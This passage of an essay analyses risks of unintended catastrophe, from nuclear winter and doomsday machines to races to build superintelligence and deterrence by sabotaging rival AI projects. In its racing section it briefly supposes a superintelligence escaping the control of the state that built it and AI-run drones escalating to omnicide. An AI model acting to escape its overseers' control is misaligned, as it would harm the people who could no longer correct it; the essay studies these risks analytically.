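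The best candidate for an accident that spread around the world is the return of an influenza virus in 1977, after an absence of about twenty years. The virus was so similar to strains from the 1950s that many scientists suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. Torres also writes that the 2009 swine flu pandemic may have resulted from a laboratory mistake in the 1970s, but this is doubtful because the 2009 virus came from strains that had been circulating in pigs.

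Such an accident might kill everyone, but past epidemics have left survivors. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed between 1 and 5 percent of the world's population. The diseases Europeans carried to the Americas may have contributed to the deaths of 90 percent of the people there, over more than a century that also included war and enslavement. Ord estimates the risk of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about 1 in 10,000 from natural pandemics and 1 in 30 from engineered ones. Other specialists call the chance of extinction from an engineered disease extremely low, though they don't rule it out.

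The gap between 1 in 30 and "extremely low" shows how little anyone knows. Part of the gap comes from definitions, since Ord's figure again includes permanent collapse. Neither estimate is limited to accidents.

### Harm done by the response

On 28 June 1914 a young Bosnian Serb, Gavrilo Princip, shot and killed two people in Sarajevo, including the heir to the Austrian throne. He wanted to free the South Slavs from Austrian rule. Within six weeks most of the great powers of Europe were at war, and the war killed millions of people. Historians disagree about whether it would have happened anyway, but governments and armies that Princip did not control caused those deaths.

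Kallenborn and Ackerman describe three ways terrorists could unintentionally do "systemic harm". One is "impeding mitigation", in which an attack leads people to give up something that would have protected them later. For example, terrorists might kill many people with an engineered disease, and governments might respond by banning much of the research that made it possible. If a far worse disease later appeared naturally, scientists might no longer have the tools to fight it.

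An attack can also have an "opportunity cost" because it uses up attention and money. After September 2001, the United States spent years concentrating on terrorism. If another large attack had the same effect, the government might neglect to prepare for something more dangerous, such as an asteroid. Finally, an attack can provoke "overreaction", in which the response creates a new danger. A state hunting for terrorists might rush a powerful AI system into use without the usual safeguards. Or attacks and repression might each provoke more of the other in many countries at once, until their governments were too weak to deal with anything else.

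Most systemic harms lead to disaster only if a second misfortune follows, such as an asteroid or a worse disease, so any particular one seems unlikely to cause extinction.

Famine after a nuclear war started by a state is a more plausible example of reactions to an attack causing most of the deaths. When harvests fail, governments stop exporting food to feed their own people. Several did so during the rice crisis of 2007–08, making rice even more expensive for everyone else. After a nuclear war many more would probably do the same, and people in countries that import most of their food would starve first.

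Even in a severe nuclear winter, much of the famine and possibly all of it could be prevented, according to research Jehn describes. The research assumes that trade continues and that people adapt very fast by planting hardier crops, growing seaweed and producing protein in industrial tanks. Jehn wrote the summary with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which promotes such foods, so some optimism is to be expected. Jehn also admits that nobody has a clear plan for keeping trade going after a nuclear war.

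A limited nuclear war might kill anywhere from tens of millions to billions of people, depending partly on what governments far from the fighting did with their grain. Each of those governments could be acting to protect its own people. An attacker can't predict the death toll from the number and size of its bombs.

### How many people have a button

In Torres's example of 500 doomsday buttons, a 1 percent chance of an accident per person per decade made doom almost certain (1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3 percent). If each person's chance is 0.1 percent, the total falls to about 39 percent, and at 0.01 percent it falls to about 5 percent. To keep the risk to the world below 1 percent per decade, each of the 500 would need an accident rate of no more than about 1 in 50,000 per decade. People do run some dangerous machinery that safely, but usually after learning how from a long series of smaller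 accidents, and the first accident with a doomsday button would leave nobody to learn from it.

Whether the accidents are independent matters just as much. Suppose all 500 buttons are the same model, and there is a one-in-ten chance that the model has a fault. If it does, each button has a 10 percent chance of going off by itself in a decade, and if it doesn't, none of them ever will. Each holder still has a 1 percent risk of an accident, as in Torres's example, but the chance of doom is only about 10 percent, because there is a 90 percent chance that none of the buttons is faulty.

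Requiring two people to press each button can also lower the risk, if their mistakes are unrelated. The chance that both make a mistake in a given decade is then 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01 percent, and the risk from 500 such buttons falls from 99 percent per decade to about 5 percent. Rules that require two officers to launch a missile are based on this idea. But if both officers see the same false alarm on the same screen, their mistakes are closely related, and the second officer may add very little protection.

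The last assumption, that one accident is enough to end everything, is true of a doomsday button by definition but probably not of any existing weapon. Suppose each of the nine nuclear-armed states has the same 1 percent error rate, one accidental attack in ten leads to a full-scale war, and one such war in a hundred ends humanity. The chance of extinction is then roughly 9 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01, or about 1 in 11,000 per decade, but the chance of a full-scale war is about 1 in 110.

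These numbers are all invented, and they mainly show that Torres's example describes a world where far more people have weapons, and the weapons are much more destructive than ours. The example is a good argument against ever creating that world, because it wouldn't last even if most of the people in it were sane and careful.

### Whether knowing the danger restores restraint

If a limited attack can destroy more than intended, the wish to survive might deter even that attack. A government that knows a limited nuclear war could starve its own people has a selfish reason not to start one. Some scientists call this "self-assured destruction", because the attacker would suffer even if the enemy never fired back. The astronomer Carl Sagan, who helped introduce the idea of nuclear winter, made this argument in the 1980s. Ross recounts that Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped develop the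 hydrogen bomb, answered that the effects on the climate were too uncertain to predict.

Teller was right about the uncertainties, but they should not make a cautious government feel much safer. The secure government in an earlier example would accept at most a 5 percent risk of catastrophe. Suppose it is considering an attack that would certainly ruin it if Robock's group is right and do it no harm if the Los Alamos group is right. It would call off the attack if it thought there was more than a 5 percent chance that Robock's group was right, even if it wasn't convinced that a nuclear winter would follow.

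Some evidence suggests that the danger has influenced leaders. In 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". According to Rutgers University's *Willful Ignorance of the Global Impact of Nuclear War*, the discovery of nuclear winter played a key role in the arms reductions that followed. The size of that role is hard to determine because the two countries had other reasons to cut their arsenals, including cost and the end of the Cold War.

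According to the same source, nuclear planning now largely ignores long-term effects on climate and food. If so, the knowledge exists but may not reach the people who need it. A state may even have reason to ignore it, because an enemy may doubt the threats of a government that openly believes using its nuclear weapons would starve its own population. Ross quotes a Los Alamos scientist who worried that fear of using nuclear weapons might affect the United States more than other countries. Every nuclear power can make this argument about its rivals, and if they all do, none of them will take the danger as seriously as it should.

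The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nuclear winter* (2026) asks whether research on wars that might not cause an irreversible nuclear winter could make the use of nuclear weapons more likely. It might, if a planner read that using 50 warheads was safe and took that as permission. But keeping such research secret would leave planners to guess, and an optimistic planner would probably guess wrong. It seems better to publish the research and emphasize that the number of warheads used also depends on the enemy.

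Knowing about the danger is least likely to restrain a leader who has already lost everything, or a state whose own harvests would survive. It also helps little during a false alarm, when officers may believe the war has already started. It can help long before an alarm, when governments decide where to put their missiles, how many people have to agree to a launch and how long to wait for a second radar to confirm the first.

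## How states seeking security can raise the risk for everyone

A government that is afraid of its neighbors usually buys weapons. The neighbors can't be sure the weapons are only for defense, so they buy more of their own, which gives the first government more reason to be afraid. The political scientist John Herz named this the security dilemma in 1950. It can happen even if every government wants only to survive, because no authority above them can protect the peaceful ones.

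Robert Jervis, who developed the idea of the security dilemma in the 1970s, argued that it is worst when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell a defensive weapon from an offensive one. A fortress on the border doesn't frighten the neighbors much, because it can't move. But a long-range missile looks the same whether its owner plans to strike first or only to strike back.

### Kahn's doomsday machine

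In 1960 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, imagined the most extreme weapon a frightened state could build, a doomsday machine. It was a computer linked to enough nuclear bombs to destroy the Earth. If an enemy attacked the United States, the computer would set them off, and nobody could stop it. According to Air Force Magazine's *Herman Kahn’s Doomsday Machine* (2014), Kahn didn't want anyone to build it. He invented it to show how crazy it was to assume, as most experts then did, that any nuclear war would immediately become total.

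A machine that retaliates automatically would force an enemy to take the threat of retaliation seriously. Governments make that threat to prevent an attack. Once the attack has happened, retaliating doesn't bring anyone back, and a government that still has something to save may be better off not doing it. An enemy who expects this may not take the threat seriously if the government can still choose whether to retaliate.

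A government that wants to survive could therefore have a good reason to build a machine that might destroy it. Suppose it faces a 10 percent chance of a nuclear attack over the next decade. It values peace at 1, extinction at 0, and life after an attack at 0.2, because some of its people would survive. Its prospects without the machine are worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.92. Suppose the machine would cut the chance of an attack to 1 percent but ensure that nobody survived one. If a is the chance that the machine goes off by accident, the government's prospects with it are worth about 0.99 − a. This is more than 0.92 when a is below 7 percent, so in that case the government should build the machine.

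The machine greatly increases the danger to everyone else. If an attack would kill 100 million people without the machine, the expected death toll is 10 million. With a machine that never malfunctions, the expected death toll is 1 percent of eight billion, or 80 million. With a 5 percent risk of an accident, which the government would still accept, it is about 480 million.

According to the Hudson Institute, Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to cause accidents and controllable. The doomsday machine isn't controllable enough. In a passage quoted in Quotewise's *Herman Kahn*, he conceded that it might be the most likely to deter, but objected that a failure "kills too many people and kills them too automatically". Replacing the computer with human operators didn't satisfy him either. He doubted that the United States or NATO would spend billions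 of dollars to give a few individuals such power over the world.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built something fairly close to Kahn's machine. On 13 November 1984, according to Blair (1993), American intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles launched 40 minutes apart. The first carried a radio transmitter that sent the launch order to the second, though the launches looked like an ordinary test. In a war, similar rockets could have sent the order to thousands of warheads after the country's leaders were dead.

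Soviet engineers devised this system, called Perimeter, in the 1970s so that a surprise attack could not disable the arsenal. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* reports that it came into service in 1985, when the Soviet government believed that President Reagan was not afraid to start a nuclear war.

Blair described the launch as automatic, but ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* gives people a larger role, drawing on Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who helped build the system. Officials first had to switch Perimeter on during a crisis. It then monitored seismic, radiation and air pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion. If it detected one, it tried to contact the political and military leaders. If nobody answered, the conditions for retaliation were met, but officers in a protected bunker still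 had to carry out the launch. ABC News reports that Soviet planners considered a version with no people involved but rejected it.

Perimeter may even have made war less likely. Leaders who fear that a first strike will kill them have a reason to fire as soon as an alarm sounds. If they know that retaliation will follow even if they die, they can wait to find out whether the alarm is real. In a false alarm like the one Stanislav Petrov faced, a few more minutes could prevent a mistaken launch.

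The Soviet government kept the system secret because it feared the Americans would find a way to disable it. The secrecy was less absurd than it looks, because even a secret machine could make Soviet leaders less hasty. But an enemy can't fear a machine it has never heard of, as a character points out in Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*.

### North Korea's automatic strike

In a law of September 2022, North Korea announced that if an attack endangers the command system of its nuclear forces, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" under a plan made in advance. The same law reserves decisions about nuclear weapons for Kim Jong Un, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*.

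38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022) argues that it suits Kim to prepare an order to retaliate if he is killed, with units and targets assigned in advance. He could have named a successor to give the order instead. But the successor might prefer to stay alive and do nothing, as the survival argument implies, and an enemy who expected that might risk killing Kim. A named successor could also become a rival while Kim is alive. Letting commanders decide would make accidents more likely, and Kim replaces his generals too often to seem to trust them. A prepared order avoids most of these problems.

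It also makes Kim himself the obvious target. South Korea has a strategy called "Kill Chain" for striking first if a North Korean attack seems imminent. Kim has promised fast retaliation in response, but the faster he can retaliate, the more reason South Korea and the United States have to act before he does. If he doubts that his prepared order would get through in a war, he has a reason to fire while he still can. This is the same security dilemma, but each side may have only minutes to respond.

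The law's wording adds to the danger. An attack only has to put the command system "in danger", so a conventional air raid or a cyberattack might count. APLN's *Comparing North Korea’s Nuclear Forces Policy Laws* warns that the new clauses greatly increase the risk of nuclear use through accident, miscalculation or miscommunication.

In March 2026 North Korea revised its constitution. Article 89 now lets Kim Jong Un delegate the use of nuclear weapons to a command body, according to *North Korea adds territorial clause, expands nuclear powers* (Kwon, 2026). Park Won-gon, a North Korea specialist quoted there, thinks the aim is to allow fast or preemptive strikes, and that a response might go ahead even if Kim could not decide. The government did not publish the text online until November, according to *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026).

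Bulin, in *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike*, suggests that Kim was reacting to attacks on other leaders. American forces had seized President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela in January, and Israel had killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February. North Korea's parliament approved the constitutional changes just over three weeks later, which fits this explanation. But Kim had wanted to revise other parts of the constitution since at least January 2024, and outsiders can only guess why he wanted the nuclear provision.

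If Kim delegates launch authority, the people he appoints could refuse to fire, but they could also fire by mistake. North Korea's arsenal is also growing. Han (2026) estimates in *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* that the country had about 60 to 100 nuclear weapons in July 2026 and could produce enough material for 7 to 18 more each year.

Automatic retaliation could become dangerous even without nuclear weapons. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) describe a future in which governments defend their borders with millions of AI-controlled drones. During negotiations, leaders try to look tough by programming stricter "red lines" into the drones. One violation triggers a counterattack, which crosses another red line, and leaders who try to stop the escalation look weak. Almost everyone dies in the war that follows. Critch and Tsimerman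 classify this as intentional omnicide because the drones' owners intended to kill some people, but it counts as an unintended catastrophe here because none of the governments wanted to kill everyone.

### A race to be first

States that fear falling behind may also hurry and take fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyzes this with a simple mathematical model of a race to build artificial intelligence. The model can also apply to any other technology that gives a large advantage to whoever gets it first.

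In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works properly.

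A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own, and all the teams choose the same s. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to it, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/n. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain no longer exceeds the cost. At that point se/μ = 1/n, which gives

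s = μ/(en).

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en). (If μ is at least as large as en, the teams choose complete safety and the risk is zero.) With μ = 1, meaning that dropping all precautions can just make up for the largest possible gap in skill, the formula gives these risks:

| | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 50% | 0% |
| Five teams | 80% | 60% |

For all of these teams, no outcome is worse than a disaster. They still run enormous risks because refusing to gamble wouldn't keep things as they are. In the earlier formula, p < 1 − S/W, S is now the value of letting a rival win. If S is 0, any risk below 100 percent is acceptable to them.

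Surprisingly, the model also implies that disaster can become more likely when teams know more. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, and μ = 2, so that skill matters more. If neither team knows its own skill or the other's, both choose complete safety. If each knows only its own skill, the chance of disaster is one in three, because a team that knows it is weak compensates by taking risks. If both know each other's skill as well as their own, the chance is about 42 percent, because the stronger team cuts its precautions whenever the other is close behind.

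The percentages aren't predictions, since nobody knows the real values of μ or e. The model assumes that precautions always slow a team down, although some safety work makes a product more useful. It also assumes that the teams can't agree to be careful and that no government can force them to be. These assumptions probably make the model too pessimistic. Others could make it too optimistic, because the model assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster and caps enmity at 1, which excludes teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. The general lesson still seems sound, because it requires only that haste is dangerous and losing is bad.

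### When each state accepts a small risk

Many dangerous projects have no natural end point. For example, several states can run secret biological weapons programs at the same time, and each program might cause an accident. Suppose five states each accept a 5 percent risk per decade of causing a worldwide catastrophe, and the risks are independent. The chance that all five get through the decade safely is 0.95^5, or about 77 percent, so the world faces a risk of about 23 percent.

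Each government may have accepted a 5 percent risk, but none of them agreed to 23 percent, and neither did the people in other countries. If the five states take the same risk every decade for a century, the chance of a catastrophe is about 92 percent. The risks combine in the same way as those from the 500 doomsday buttons that Torres imagined, but here each state gets something in return for the risk it creates.

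If one of the five shuts down its program, the risk per decade falls from about 23 percent to 19 percent. That state becomes only slightly safer and gives up everything it hoped to gain from the program. Suppose each state would accept up to a 10 percent risk to keep its program. Each then does better by continuing, whatever the others do, although all five would be better off if they all stopped. Even a government that fully understands the danger can therefore be right, from its own point of view, to continue unless it can get the others to stop too.

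### The case for and against racing to superintelligence

Superintelligence means AI that is far better than people at nearly all mental tasks. Some of the world's richest companies are trying to build it. In the United States, people who want to build it quickly usually cite China as their reason.

Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, collected several examples. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said in 2021 that China wasn't busy stopping things because of regulation. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told US senators in 2023 that regulation might slow American industry so much that China or somebody else would make faster progress. These are fairly ordinary arguments about economic competition.

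In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that countries with superintelligence would completely dominate countries without it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Later that year, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended funding an AI program like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

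The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the commission cited no evidence that the Chinese government was seeking a decisive advantage from AI. In early 2025 Mateusz found that the government seemed more interested in particular uses of AI. If so, an American crash program could have started the race its supporters said was already under way.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept, for the sake of argument, the two main assumptions behind racing to build superintelligence. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome even nuclear deterrence. The second is that states know this and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman then argue that the same assumptions make racing extremely dangerous, for three reasons.

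The first danger is war. A nuclear-armed state that sees a rival about to gain the power to disarm it has reason to attack the rival's data centers and chip factories before the rival succeeds. It might expect a cyberattack or a limited strike not to escalate. The rival can avoid this risk only if other states don't understand the technology, don't know about the project, or think they can win the race themselves. But the argument for racing depends on states understanding the technology. A project that large is unlikely to stay secret, and if other states think they can win, the rival's victory is far from certain.

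The race could also end with nobody in control. A superintelligence that could defeat the armies of great powers could presumably defeat the state that built it. Katzke and Futerman add that it would give that state a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew very quickly, since rivals could otherwise catch up. Losing control is also theoretically most likely when abilities grow quickly, and a race leaves less time to prepare.

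Even if the builders keep control of the system, they would have extraordinary power over their own country. Katzke and Futerman doubt that American democracy could survive this, especially if a small group had developed the system quickly and in secret. Winning the race may therefore end the form of government that the state was trying to protect.

They conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", in which each state prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 1 to a state, racing alone 0.8, racing against a rival 0.4, and holding back while the rival races 0. Let q be the state's estimate of the chance that its rival will hold back. Restraint is worth q and racing is worth 0.8q + 0.4(1 − q), so restraint is better if q is more than two-thirds. A state that is 60 percent confident its rival will hold back will race, but if inspections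 raised its confidence to 70 percent, it would hold back too.

This is more hopeful than the five-state example, where each state did better by continuing no matter what the others did. Which example fits better depends on how much a state would gain by racing alone. If its leaders think they could win safely, they may prefer winning to mutual restraint, and inspections would not be enough to stop them.

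Inspections may also be hard to carry out. Political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe think arms control won't work well for AI, because its civilian and military uses are so closely connected that inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets (in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*). Katzke and Futerman, however, expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. Vaynman and Volpe seem closer to the truth, since the companies leading the race sell their most advanced systems to ordinary customers. They suggest that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" that would require military AI to carry distinguishing marks, such as watermarks or separate hardware. This could make armies easier to monitor, but it wouldn't do much to slow the development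 of superintelligence.

The collection also contains a disagreement about speed. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues that competition is already making companies neglect safety and security, and that the consequences will get worse as AI systems improve. The political scientist Sarah Kreps worries more about a long period in which governments don't know how far their rivals have got and might miscalculate. She thinks a faster and more open race could be more stable.

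The racing model supports Brundage's view, because teams in it take more risks when they know more about each other. But Kreps is concerned about a different risk, so publishing a laboratory's progress could reassure foreign generals and also make rival engineers cut corners. Openness would help most if states used it to check that everyone was being careful, and not only to see who was ahead.

Mateusz raises another possibility, that no decisive advantage is available soon enough to matter. The United States and China might then spend years racing for one and end up in a standoff like the Cold War, with better weapons on both sides. Part of this skepticism was about whether AI could greatly speed up its own development, which has become more plausible now that AI does a growing share of the research at leading companies. But the outcome of a race still depends on whether faster research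 would give a state power over rivals with nuclear weapons.

### Deterring the race by threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes deterring states from racing for dominance. The proposal still includes economic competition, but it tries to discourage any state from seeking a monopoly on superintelligence. Schmidt is the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang is an AI entrepreneur who said in 2023 that the United States had to move fastest.

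Hendrycks and colleagues describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state aggressively tries to dominate others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They might start by secretly interfering with the training of an AI system and go as far as bombing data centers. A state that expects this has less reason to try. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already close to this situation, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage and every state has a reason to fear a rival's success. They want governments to make the arrangement safer by agreeing on steps of escalation, building data centers far from cities and letting other states see what happens inside them.

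The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak in one important respect. A nuclear power can wait until it is attacked to retaliate, but a state trying to stop a rival's AI system would have to act before the system was finished, and so would have to guess how close the rival is and what it plans to do. Hendrycks and colleagues recognize this difficulty and list defining thresholds for escalation among the problems that have no neat technical solution.

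Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that leaders act on their beliefs about AI, whether or not those beliefs are true. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a rival is about to gain the power to destroy it. It thinks bombing the rival's data centers would prevent this but carry a 5 percent risk of a ruinous nuclear war. If the government cares only about its own survival, it should bomb them. If the rival was actually years away from gaining that power, the government has taken a 5 percent risk of ruin for nothing.

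Mueller also points out that the victim of a cyberattack or an assassination may not know who was responsible. That makes covert sabotage tempting, because the victim can't easily punish it and might blame the wrong country. Mueller discusses protecting and hiding AI facilities as one defense, but hiding them would make rivals more suspicious and could lead them to strike earlier. It also conflicts with the openness that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend.

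James Fearon, a political scientist who also contributed to the collection, questions whether states need to attack. He doubts that even very advanced AI could find and destroy all of a well-prepared enemy's nuclear weapons, or stop every missile. No army can test such an attack in advance, and the defender can use decoys, move its weapons around at random and disconnect its systems from outside networks. If he is right and governments believe him, they have much less reason to bomb anyone's data centers, but they might not believe him.

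In the early 1960s, as Hendrycks and colleagues recall, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program but decided against it, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. A state can be very afraid of a rival's new weapon and still decide to live with it. That restraint is good for peace, but it also makes a threat to sabotage AI less credible.

### Agents of Doom

Luke Kemp, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, thinks that powerful institutions like these are the main source of danger. In a 2021 BBC article he called them "Agents of Doom". He blames the threats from nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technologies on "secretive, unchecked, power", a phrase quoted by CSER, his research center at the time.

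The essay *who shapes global risk* points out that individuals can't build nuclear weapons or noticeably change the climate by themselves. The United States and Russia own almost 90 percent of the world's nuclear weapons, and 28 companies do most of the work of making and maintaining the American ones. About 100 producers account for most carbon dioxide emissions, and only a few companies can afford to build the most advanced AI. The essay argues that these organizations don't want to ruin the world, but accept the risk because they can keep the profits while everyone shares the losses, and because they fear their competitors.

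An organization like this is dangerous partly because it is good at surviving. It can outlast its leaders, hide its mistakes and lobby against rules that would restrict it. Kahn was too confident that the United States would never pay to give a few individuals such power, since its president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent.

The essay also describes a similar conclusion that Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson reached about biological weapons. An attacker must complete several difficult steps, including having the idea, testing it, avoiding capture and spreading the disease widely. Suppose there are five steps, and a lone attacker has a 10 percent chance of completing each while a large institution has an 80 percent chance. The lone attacker would succeed about once in 100,000 attempts (0.1^5), and the institution about once in three (0.8^5). One institution that tried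 would therefore be as dangerous as roughly 33,000 lone attackers. This could change if technology made the steps much easier for individuals.

Kemp is right that the danger is concentrated, but the ability to cause a catastrophe is only part of the risk. A large institution usually has much stronger reasons than a lone fanatic not to release a deadly disease. Responsibility is also hard to assign. An oil company's emissions come mostly from customers burning what it sells, and a state may build weapons because another state threatened it. According to Burlington Gazette's *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, Kemp has more recently blamed "psychopathic" corporations and rulers. Some leaders may deserve the description, but ordinary people could produce every result in the racing model.

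In 2023 Torres proposed combining Kemp's approach with the earlier work on people who want to destroy the world, because humanity faces both dangers. The two can also combine, as they may have in 2001, when someone mailed letters containing anthrax to American journalists and politicians, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army laboratory that worked on defenses against biological weapons. If the FBI was right, a program meant to protect the country gave one man the training and anthrax he needed to attack it. Kemp's theory explains why the laboratory had anthrax, but not why Ivins would mail it, which requires a theory about individuals.

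### Whether deterrence has kept the peace

Defenders of nuclear deterrence can answer that the most heavily armed states have avoided the worst wars. No two great powers have fought an all-out war since the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949. Hendrycks and colleagues partly credit mutual assured destruction with preventing nuclear war. Without nuclear weapons, the United States and the Soviet Union might well have fought a third world war with tanks and bombers.

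This is a serious argument, because wars between great powers can kill tens of millions of people even without nuclear weapons. The wish to survive probably made American and Soviet leaders more cautious. But trade, memories of the Second World War, and luck may also have helped keep the long peace.

The record is also too short to show that the risk is low. If the chance of a nuclear war had been 1 percent every year since 1949, the chance of avoiding one for all 77 years would have been about 46 percent. At 3 percent a year, it would have been about 10 percent. The record is therefore some evidence against a risk as high as 3 percent a year but almost none against 1 percent, which would still make a nuclear war more likely than not over the next century.

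Suppose deterrence prevents one conventional world war every fifty years, and each would have killed 70 million people. That saves an average of 1.4 million lives a year. A full-scale nuclear war might kill five billion people, mostly through famine. Deterrence would then kill more people than it saves, on average, if it creates an annual risk of such a war above about 1 in 3,600. Nobody can tell from 77 years without a nuclear war whether the real risk is above or below that figure.

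## Whether conquest of the world by one state would count as an existential catastrophe

Torres gave two different answers to this question in 2016. In February, Torres wrote that one could call a North Korean takeover of the world a catastrophe "of near-existential proportions", depending on its long-term consequences for humanity. In August, Torres imagined North Korea becoming a world government with "absolutist control over the global population until Earth became unlivable", and called that an existential catastrophe without qualification.

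The two statements are consistent because only the second specifies how long the rule lasts. Duration is also the only difference between a ten-year Reich and a permanent one. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948. Earth will probably stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, until the slowly brightening Sun makes it too hot. A regime that lasted that long would rule everyone born after its victory, except anyone who had left the planet.

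*Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) uses a similar example to show what is wrong with counting only extinction. A totalitarian regime takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano throws up so much ash that farming fails for decades and everyone dies. Humanity had already lost most of its future when the regime became impossible to remove, and if the volcano hadn't killed everyone, something else eventually would have. Yet if only extinction counts, the catastrophe is the eruption rather than the takeover.

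### Three tests

Bostrom listed permanent enslavement, along with genocide, as a harm that is local but terminal. A permanent conquest of the world might do to everyone what enslavement does to one people. Whether a particular conquest would be an existential catastrophe depends on three questions:

1. Scope: does the conqueror control all of humanity?
2. Badness: if its rule lasted, would it destroy most of what the future could have been worth?
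3. Permanence: will its rule last for all or nearly all of humanity's future?

The simplest consideration is how much of the world the state controls. If it ruled a fifth of humanity forever and left other countries alone, that would be terrible for the people under it, but everyone else could still have a good future. A state could control the world without governing all of it, though. It could let Iceland keep its parliament, for example, as long as it could stop anyone from resisting.

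To measure how bad a conquest would be, we can follow Greaves and set the value of immediate, painless extinction at 0 and the value of the future humanity could expect without the conquest at 1. An existential catastrophe destroys a large fraction of that value. Greaves suggests that this might mean 90 percent, but thinks 50 percent would also be reasonable. A future can also have a value below 0, if it contains so much suffering that extinction would have been better.

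### Four kinds of conquest

| Conquest | All of humanity? | Bad enough? | Permanent? | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brutal empire lasting 80 years | Yes | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Mild permanent hegemony | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Disputed |
| Permanent totalitarian rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless only extinction counts |
| Conquest that kills most of the conquered | Yes | Depends on the survivors' future | The deaths are, but the rule may not be | Disputed |

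A brutal empire that ruled the whole world for 80 years might well be the worst thing that had ever happened. About 130 million babies are born each year, and at that rate more than 18 billion people would spend some or all of their lives under it. But if humanity would otherwise last another million years, which is roughly typical for a mammal species, 80 years is less than 0.01 percent of its future. Even if each year of the empire did as much harm as ten good years do good, the loss would be less than 0.1 percent of that future's value.

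This calculation assumes that humanity recovers afterward, but an empire with nuclear weapons might fall in a civil war that kills everyone. It also assumes that people who don't exist yet matter as much as people who do. For someone who cares only about people alive today, it hardly matters whether the conquest lasts 80 years or forever, because 80 years is about a lifetime.

In a mild permanent hegemony, one state rules everyone. People are safe and comfortable and can mostly live as they like, but they can never replace their rulers. The state bans anything that might threaten its position, such as new technologies or settlements on other planets. Bostrom would count this as an existential catastrophe if it stopped humanity from ever developing further, even if nobody minded. His example is Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, in which most people are content.

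An EA Forum article on dystopia gives an even milder example. Suppose everyone lived as well as the most privileged people in today's richest countries, forever. A classical utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, might call that a dystopia, because future technology could make people's lives far better. If humanity could otherwise expect a future a thousand times better, this world keeps only 0.1 percent of the value. Someone who thinks safety, friendship and a decent income are most of what matters might say it keeps 80 percent. These two people could therefore disagree about whether a hegemony was a catastrophe even if they agreed on every fact about it.

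A mild hegemony might even be an improvement. Suppose a good future is worth 100, extinction is worth 0, and rival states have a 50 percent chance of eventually destroying humanity. The expected value of the future is then 50. A hegemony that prevented extinction and led to a future worth 80 would be a large gain. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an event that greatly increases the expected value of the future an "existential eucatastrophe".

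This argument is dangerous because any would-be conqueror can claim to bring peace. It also holds only if a mild hegemony stays mild. Torres points out that a benevolent world government might grow out of the United Nations or the European Union, and that a demagogue might then take it over. If the chance of such a takeover is 1 percent per century, the chance of one within 10,000 years is about 63 percent (1 − 0.99^100). If the tyrant's rule can't be undone, a mild hegemony is likely to end as a permanent tyranny.

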